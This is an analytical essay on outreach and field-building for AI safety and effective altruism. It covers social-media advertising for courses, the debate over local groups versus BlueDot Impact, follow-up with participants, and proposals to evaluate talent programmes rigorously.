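There was a debate in December 2025 about whether EA should compete for attention on social media at all. In *Bella's Quick takes*, Bella (2025) argued that the movement had formed its habits in the early 2010s and had fallen behind as people moved to other kinds of content. Yarrow Bouchard thought money for short videos and short text posts would be wasted, and preferred long videos, podcasts and blogs.

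Gáspár answered that a short post can be a "hook" that interests someone enough to read something longer or take a course, without having to explain AI safety or EA itself. Bouchard doubted that people who are scrolling want to leave the platform, and had noticed comedians with large followings on TikTok who could barely get anyone to watch them on YouTube. Gáspár replied that people don't have to leave, because some ads open a small form inside the platform. They enter their contact details and carry on scrolling, and the organisers email them later, when they may be more willing to read.

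The Hungarian groups had used such forms and called the people who filled them in "leads". Leads also received the AI safety newsletter, which grew from 140 recipients in October 2023 to 530 in December 2024. The share who opened it fell from 82% to 68%, probably because some leads never joined a course, but the number who opened it tripled, from 115 to 357. A form that takes seconds to fill in attracts many people who are only slightly interested, which the organisers accepted.

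Two other readers worried about how marketing affects EA's ideas and audience. Pablo pointed to the "fidelity model", the view that EA should spread its ideas in ways that keep them intact. Gáspár said that a short post contains less information but need not distort anything if its purpose is to lead people to the full version. Kestrel thought that EA attracts people who like unglamorous work and dislike heavy marketing, and that standard methods might drive them away. Kestrel was mainly concerned about promoting EA's general principles, and thought that marketing for AI safety was going really well, so well that Kestrel felt uneasy about it.

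Gáspár conceded that EA marketing was "still in its infancy". Researchers had tested how people respond to different descriptions of EA, but nobody knew how to attract the most talent per dollar. Amplify was only beginning to compare LinkedIn with Meta and to track people over the longer term.

*Marketing Messages Trial for GWWC Giving Guide Campaign*, an earlier experiment on Facebook, compared messages, videos and audiences for a guide to effective giving. The best message was that few donors consider effectiveness, even though the best charities achieve much more than others. The trial collected email addresses for as little as $8 each, which is useful to a group that wants addresses, but its results don't show which message will attract the few people who go on to work in AI safety. Those people may not be the ones who respond to the most popular ad.

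### Reaching people who already have jobs

In its appeal, Amplify also argued for advertising to experienced professionals. Students can hear about a course through university newsletters and careers fairs, but organisers have no comparable way to reach mid-career professionals, who could fill the senior roles the team considered more valuable. In February 2026 Gáspár published a guest post on this kind of outreach, written by the marketing lead of a Christian career-advice charity. *Why Christians for Impact Invests in Marketing (BC #15)* (Voica, 2026) describes two years of work on social media and search.

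Monthly visits to the Christians for Impact website rose from a few hundred to about 10,000, and the charity received more than 150 new applications for career advice. Instagram was its strongest channel and brought more than 70 people to a London conference in 2025. But many of the people best suited to its advice were mid-career, and LinkedIn was a better place to find them. The charity posted there from its director's personal account because Voica believes people trust individuals more than organisations.

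The results are less informative about paid ads, because Voica counts their effects together with those of unpaid posts and better search rankings, and acknowledges that the charity can't tell exactly which platform produced which results. Voica describes two people who changed careers. One found the charity through Google, and the other heard about it from a friend who had found it that way. One was a student and the other a recent graduate, so neither is an example of reaching a mid-career professional. In a funding application on Manifund, the charity reported a marketing budget of about $1,000 a month and asked for $40,000 for an eight-month campaign, half of it for ads.

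*Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes a LinkedIn post about AI safety from May 2026. The writer, a former Google employee, appealed to people who had lost their jobs and got 27 calls within a day. A small grant from BlueDot Impact then paid to run the post as an ad for 12 days. The calls seem to have come through the writer's own network and reputation, before the ad ran.

The case for paid ads is clearer at Consultants for Impact, which helps management consultants move into high-impact careers. In late 2024 it hired the agency Effct.org, which ran a campaign on Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn through 2025. The agency began with jokes about consulting, then offered a free guide to giving and told stories of consultants who had changed careers. At first it sought only attention, then newsletter subscribers, and finally applications for career advice. Applications from social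 media rose from 18 in the previous year to more than 212, and the newsletter gained more than 11,000 subscribers.

The agency's founder reported these results in 2026 and warned readers of the conflict of interest. The founder did not publish the cost, saying only that the agency's services had cost much less than a full-time marketing employee, and did not say how many people had changed careers. The agency conservatively estimated that the campaign reached 10,000 to 15,000 consultants. Unless most of them subscribed, which is hard to believe, either the estimate is far too low or many subscribers were not consultants. The rise in applications is more impressive, since applying for advice takes more effort than joining a mailing list.

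### Why the ads failed in Turkey

EA Turkey spent about $250 on Meta ads over two weeks and got no applicants. *Cost-Effectiveness Of Outreach Channels That Brought 100+ Applicants to EA Turkey Fellowships* (guneyulasturker, 2025) compares the ads with all the group's other outreach for its five-week online course, which drew about 100 applications. The organisers concluded that asking 36 of their most engaged members to tell friends about the course had worked best.

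The organisers' numbers don't quite support that ranking. Referrals, the debating community, an influencer and a newsletter ad together brought in about 70% of applications, or roughly 70. The influencer accounted for 35, debating groups for about 20 and the newsletter for five, which leaves only about ten for referrals unless some people were counted more than once. The organisers warned that their data were messy, and they found the influencer's applicants weaker than the others, but personal contacts clearly did better than Meta.

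The newsletter ad was also paid for, at a heavy discount. Although it went out after the deadline, three of the five people it brought in were mid-career or senior professionals.

EA Turkey's $250 should have brought about 11 applicants at Budapest's average cost per applicant, and about five at the rate of Budapest's worst campaign. It brought none, which is unlikely to be bad luck alone. James Herbert of EA Netherlands suggested that the sign-up process was a reason. EA Turkey had sent people straight to the full application, while EA Netherlands has them fill in a short form on Instagram and then sends emails encouraging them to apply. EA Netherlands spends about €1,000 on Instagram for each round of its course, which typically raises applications from about 30 to about 100, or roughly €14 for each extra one. Herbert pointed out that a completed form also gives Meta's software a stronger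 signal than a click does about who should see the ad next.

This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. The Hungarian groups described the short form as a recent addition, so their early ads probably worked without it. Those campaigns were also small, and Gáspár was a beginner too. The audiences differed more. Gáspár advertised around one city, where he found foreign students who were looking for a community and had few other ways to hear about his group. EA Turkey advertised to a whole country. Consultants for Impact also had a well-defined audience, along with an experienced agency and more than a year to drop the ads that didn't work.

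The spring 2023 campaign in Budapest failed because Meta didn't spend the budget. In *Do you have any impressions about the role of social media*, an organiser of a programme for teenagers partly blamed technical problems with the account for poor results on Meta. The organiser also suspected that similar programmes had done better because they offered participants money. EA Turkey could have tested Herbert's explanation by running the same ads again with a short form, for about another $250.

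## Local groups, BlueDot and support after the course, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 Gáspár had a fair idea of how to recruit strangers to a course. Some people who advised and funded new organisers doubted that local groups should run courses, because BlueDot Impact already ran a good one online. He answered them on the Field Building Blog, which he had started in January 2025.

### The Field Building Blog

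In the launch post, Gáspár wrote that he had explained the same points about funding and retreats to new organisers many times and wanted to at least have somewhere to send them. He also thought the most valuable conversations about field-building happened at conferences or between colleagues and were "just a bit too edgy" for the EA Forum, and he wanted newcomers to hear them.

One reader didn't see why the blog needed a separate site, since the Forum had more readers, a good comment system, and "quick takes" for anyone who wanted to write without hours of checking. Gáspár replied that he would post everything on the Forum too. He said organisers rarely write their views down anywhere because they have little time, few people would read them, and it is easy to sound elitist when writing about community building. This largely supports the reader's point, since a blog that also appears on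 the Forum gives nervous authors no extra protection. In January 2026 Gáspár renamed the blog Building Capacity so that it could also cover marketing, communications and culture.

### Why not just send people to BlueDot?

Grant-makers and experienced colleagues kept asking this question of organisers who planned a course. In March 2025 Gáspár called it one of the most harmful ideas in the community. He objected to people using BlueDot's existence as a reason to discourage anyone else from starting something. He had no complaint about BlueDot itself, and thought few organisations had done more for AI safety.

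Gáspár first argued that BlueDot could not reach everyone. At the time, it accepted 28% of applicants to its alignment course, 47% to its governance course and roughly 60–70% to a new five-day introduction. The longer courses started only about every three months. He had met rejected applicants he was excited about. A BlueDot staff member told him the same, adding that some good people write poor applications and get in on their third or fourth try. AI Safety Hungary's online course had taken people BlueDot had rejected or who had missed its deadline, and many were grateful.

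So there was some unmet demand, but local groups lose applicants too. In autumn 2024 only 22% of AI Safety Hungary's applicants started its course, a smaller share than BlueDot accepted for any of its courses. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since many of the Hungarian applicants probably lost interest rather than being rejected. Still, a second course helps the people BlueDot misses only if they start it.

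Gáspár also thought people underestimated how much the field could grow. The largest AI risk conference so far had drawn about 1,000 people, by his estimate, while the biggest neuroscience conferences draw 25,000. BlueDot had about 2,500 participants in 2024 and hoped to reach 10,000 in 2025. He believed Texas alone could produce that many graduates with enough organisers, but it had no statewide AI safety group. BlueDot probably missed its 2025 goal, since its 2026 course page, *Technical AI Safety*, gives a similar total for all the years since 2022.

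His other arguments were mostly about the organisers. Established organisations have few jobs to offer, and running a group is a way to learn management and build a track record. More organisers would also try more methods, though Gáspár complained that they don't share enough of what they learn. Some organisers go on to build larger projects, as BlueDot's founders did in Cambridge. A student group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris produced ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps. Groups also provide services that an online course can't. EA Netherlands hosts an office where the founders of Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, began working together, and EA Sweden acted as the formal employer for six people with grants. Gáspár added that if an AI accident suddenly brought many people to the field, it would help to have experienced organisers already in place.

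These examples show that local groups can lead to bigger projects, but Gáspár chose them because they succeeded. Nobody has counted the groups that closed after two years and led to nothing, so a grant-maker can't tell from his list how likely a new group is to become another BlueDot.

Gáspár gave several reasons why the attitude persisted. EA had professional groups in a number of countries, and nobody would tell a Swede to take the movement's online course instead of EA Sweden's. AI safety had almost no such groups, so BlueDot looked like the only option. The field also did little marketing, which made it easy to believe that only a few people were interested and that one organisation could handle them all. Some people thought anyone capable would find AI safety on their own. Local organising also had low status, partly because salaries for it had once been easy to get. Gáspár worried that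 funders were now overcorrecting by setting the bar too high.

Gáspár conceded that most people should usually still send newcomers to BlueDot unless a local group can serve them well. He said a student organiser shouldn't put a professional over 30 into a group of undergraduates. He also acknowledged that people set on research careers gain less from organising, and that anyone offered a good job at an established organisation should probably take it. BlueDot, he added, benefits from its size. AI Safety Collab had served about 400 participants for the price of a Zoom account, but Gáspár would choose BlueDot if only one of the two could exist.

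He had more trouble with the objection that advanced AI may arrive too soon for new organisations to matter. He was sympathetic to it, but expected organisers to shift from recruiting to communications, coordination and helping people who arrive on their own as advanced AI approached. He argued that they can only do this if they have already built a track record. This answer is reasonable for existing groups, but weaker for a group that would open next year and need two more years to become established.

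### What readers objected to

BlueDot's co-founder Dewi agreed with much of the post. BlueDot was a team of six doing one narrow thing, and Dewi wished it had a rival to push it, the way Puma pushed Adidas.

An AI safety researcher thought Gáspár might have misread what people were saying. The researcher sometimes recommended BlueDot's course, but far more often pointed newcomers to its curriculum, which had become the standard introductory reading. Gáspár did the same, though he thought a live course was better. He insisted that he often met people who thought BlueDot's existence made local initiatives unnecessary. He gave no examples or numbers, so it is unclear how common that view is.

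The same reader argued that AI safety, apart from governance, is not a local problem. In the reader's view, someone with energy to spare should fill a gap in the field instead of copying an existing organisation in a new city. Informal meetups could meet people's social needs. Gáspár agreed that the problem isn't local but thought the side benefits justified local groups anyway. His reply doesn't answer the objection, which was about what else the organiser could do with the time. Starting something the field lacks might teach people as much about running things as starting a local group would.

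They also disagreed about what the field lacked most. Gáspár had said mentors and managers, and the researcher said money. Gáspár accepted that money might now be the main constraint, which would make it more important to know whether local groups are worth their grants. Vasco Grilo, another reader, raised this question and proposed comparing how much good research BlueDot and local groups each add per dollar. Gáspár guessed that the best groups might beat BlueDot, and that volunteer groups probably did so by default, but he doubted that anyone had studied the question rigorously. He also thought funders might prefer making one large grant to evaluating ten small groups.

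Grilo pointed out that this trouble adds to the cost of a grant. If a $20,000 grant takes up $5,000 worth of a grant-maker's time (to use invented figures), the group has to achieve 25% more per dollar than it would if evaluation were free. An organiser who had run the Australian and New Zealand group and also taught for BlueDot expected groups at top universities, or in cities such as London and Washington, to compete best. The organiser said the useful comparison was with whatever BlueDot would do with a little more money, which nobody in the thread could specify.

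BlueDot Impact made part of the dispute easier to settle in February 2026, when Landes (2026) told groups in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that they could use its four curricula largely without permission. BlueDot also shares its discussion documents and most of its software, but it won't host the software or provide technical support. Groups may not present their version as BlueDot's own course or claim a collaboration that BlueDot hasn't agreed to, but they may issue certificates in their own name that mention the curriculum.

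An organiser can send people to BlueDot's readings and still teach them locally, as the Budapest group had been doing since 2022. The local group still has to find participants and facilitators, which was always most of the work.

### After the first course

A local group has its clearest advantage over an online course after the course ends, because an organiser in the same city can follow up with people for years. Gáspár had neglected this follow-up after his first hackathons, but in *The Three Pillars* (gergo, 2026) he made it a large part of a group's purpose. The three pillars are spreading ideas, supporting members and helping them meet each other.

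He estimates that between one and five of every 100 people who take an introductory course eventually move into EA or AI safety work, depending on how selective the course is. This is his impression of both kinds of course, and he gives no count to support it. In his 2023 argument for ads, he assumed that 5% of *promising* participants would end up in high-impact jobs. If about 30% of participants are promising, that is 1.5 per 100 participants, near the bottom of the newer range.

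Given these odds, Gáspár advises organisers to concentrate on the most motivated and talented participants and to stop feeling bad when the rest leave. He asks facilitators which participants he should contact, including any who seemed keen but dropped out, and offers them a one-to-one call. On the call he gives career advice and often introduces them to someone with similar goals. If he sees a suitable opening, he personally encourages them to apply.

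Gáspár checks on older members every four to six months. He used to assume that someone who got into a selective programme or found a job had "made it", but some of them got stuck when the programme ended or struggled in the job. Following this advice takes time that many groups don't have, as AI Safety Hungary itself found in 2024.

To free up that time, Gáspár would drop several popular activities. People enjoy introductory talks, but too few sign up for a course afterwards to justify the preparation. Career calls with complete newcomers have the same problem. He is sceptical about courting professors who don't already work on AI safety, because their funding and publications tie them to other subjects. University courses for credit attract students who want the credit, and he had heard of one at a top university that produced few committed people.

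Joint hackathons with other charities also disappointed him, because participants choose a familiar track, such as AI in healthcare, over one about existential risk. He allows exceptions to nearly all of this, such as PhD students who are just starting. The post, which got no comments, also tells new organisers to spend at least six months on proven activities before they attempt anything ambitious.

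In *Against (most) community retreats* (gergo, 2025), Gáspár argued that groups should prefer one-day summits for 60 to 200 people over subsidised retreats for about 20. He relied on *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, an analysis by Ollie of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which estimated that regional EA conferences were about 1.8 times as cost-effective as retreats, or 1.5 times under another assumption about which events would have happened anyway. The retreats in that analysis had cost about $1,500 per person. Readers pointed to other data that implied funding of about $137 per person at university retreats and $214 at city and national ones, though attendees at some of these retreats had paid part of the cost. An organiser in France had run a retreat for €156 per person, including staff time. Ollie agreed that the retreats in the sample were expensive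 but noted that conferences could be cheaper too.

Gáspár still preferred summits, though he admitted he didn't know what they cost per person. He had said he would rather have two to five times as many people at a summit for a similar total cost. At the prices his readers quoted, a summit would then have to cost between about $27 and $107 per person.

### How much help for whom

In August 2026 Gáspár published a short appeal, *Help newcomers navigate the EA landscape*. He thought too few people were helping newcomers find their way around AI safety, and that hardly anyone knew about those who were. By then he was also asking how much a programme should invest in each person. In *Knowing when to invest in people, and how much (BC #17)* (gergo, 2026), he said this should depend on the person's skills, how far they share the programme's goals, and how well they know the field. He called the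 right amount the "calibration line".

In Gáspár's view, a four-week course suits a student who has heard a pitch, and a selective three-month research programme suits someone with some background. A twelve-week course is too much for a mid-career professional who has never encountered AI safety. He would offer a short course first and let people choose the longer one, which is why he split his courses. He had heard of an academic who got a year's funding to explore AI governance, treated it as a side project, and went back to their old research. By contrast, he thought the field spent too little on people it had already helped and on city groups with professional staff.

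His model is High Impact Professionals, a career programme that accepts 11–14% of applicants. Its participants are experienced and already committed, and former participants help run it as volunteers.

Readers liked the idea and mostly suggested adding factors. One proposed reliability, since a skilled and committed volunteer may still not do what they promised. Another thought it could be rational to overspend at first, while a programme is learning what its participants need. Moneer, who works at Successif, a career service for professionals moving into AI safety, said Successif had arrived at similar factors but struggled to measure them. Applicants now polish their answers with language models, so it has become difficult to tell who shares the goals. Most of Successif's best candidates also wouldn't move, so when senior operations jobs opened in London and San Francisco, Moneer could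 recommend fewer than 10% of them.

Gáspár didn't respond to the point about measurement, which is the most important one for him to address. He accepts that the top 1–5% of graduates account for most of a programme's effect and that organisers often can't identify them beforehand. Knowing that the line exists is of limited help to an organiser who can't tell which side of it people are on.

### The study nobody has run

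All this advice assumes that courses and follow-up change what people do. In September 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator new to AI safety, examined the published evidence for 17 programmes, including BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and Apart Research, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026). No programme had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two reported how many people had answered the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. At least $70 million had gone into such programmes.

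BlueDot Impact reported that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but didn't define an impactful role or explain how it got the number. BlueDot says it has raised $71 million. AI Safety Camp, which has much less money, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

Thomas-Walters distinguishes two things that a placement figure can't show: whether the person would have entered the field anyway, and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. MATS, a research training programme that publishes more than most, found that 30% of surveyed alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated may well have found another way into the field.

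For the first question she proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one. Programmes score their applicants and accept those above a cutoff. People close to the cutoff on either side should be much alike, so if those who got in do clearly better later on, the programme is the likely reason. The method needs the old application scores, a record of who got in, and an outcome fixed in advance, such as full-time work on AI safety 18 months later. Much of the outcome data is visible on LinkedIn, so nobody has to fill in a survey. Programmes would need past applicants' consent or another documented legal basis for using their data. They would also have to pool their results, because a single cohort is too small.

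The post got 132 points and 44 comments, according to the Forum's topic page *Building the field of AI safety*, far more than anything Gáspár wrote about local courses. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program's main aim is to speed up careers, and that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had evaluated it in detail but had not published the results. When another reader suggested admitting some applicants by lottery, Kidd objected that mentors choose their own fellows and that there was no time to waste a cohort. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her design is retrospective and would not change admissions. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response and said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

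Someone who had worked with ML4Good made the best objection. In a cohort of 15, the top three may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a study of people near the cutoff would not measure the programme's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make its largest difference near the cutoff. Either could be right. This matters for Gáspár because his advice to concentrate on a few exceptional people depends on the assumption that they need the help.

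Gáspár's own records could not settle the question, because AI Safety Hungary's published figures show how many people applied and started, but not how many it rejected or how they scored. Applicants who never turned up are a poor comparison group because they were probably less interested from the start. A group with more good applicants than places could fill the last few places by lottery, as one reader suggested for larger programmes, and follow everyone in the lottery.

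There would still be too few participants to reliably detect an effect. Suppose 1% of applicants would enter the field without a course and 5% would after one, which is a generous guess. A simple comparison would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the course only doubled the rate, from 2.5% to 5%, the comparison would need about 900 people in each group. About 107 people started the four Hungarian rounds with full counts.

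The question about employers is easier for Gáspár to answer for two of the three people whom Amplify's team named as successes, because they went to work for AI Safety Hungary. The group knows who else applied for those jobs and whether it would have hired them.

BlueDot is large enough to run the bigger study. It had about 2,500 participants in 2024 and rejected most applicants to its alignment course. If it looked up what the rejected applicants are doing now, it would also learn how many found another way into the field, a question Gáspár and his critics argued about in March 2025.
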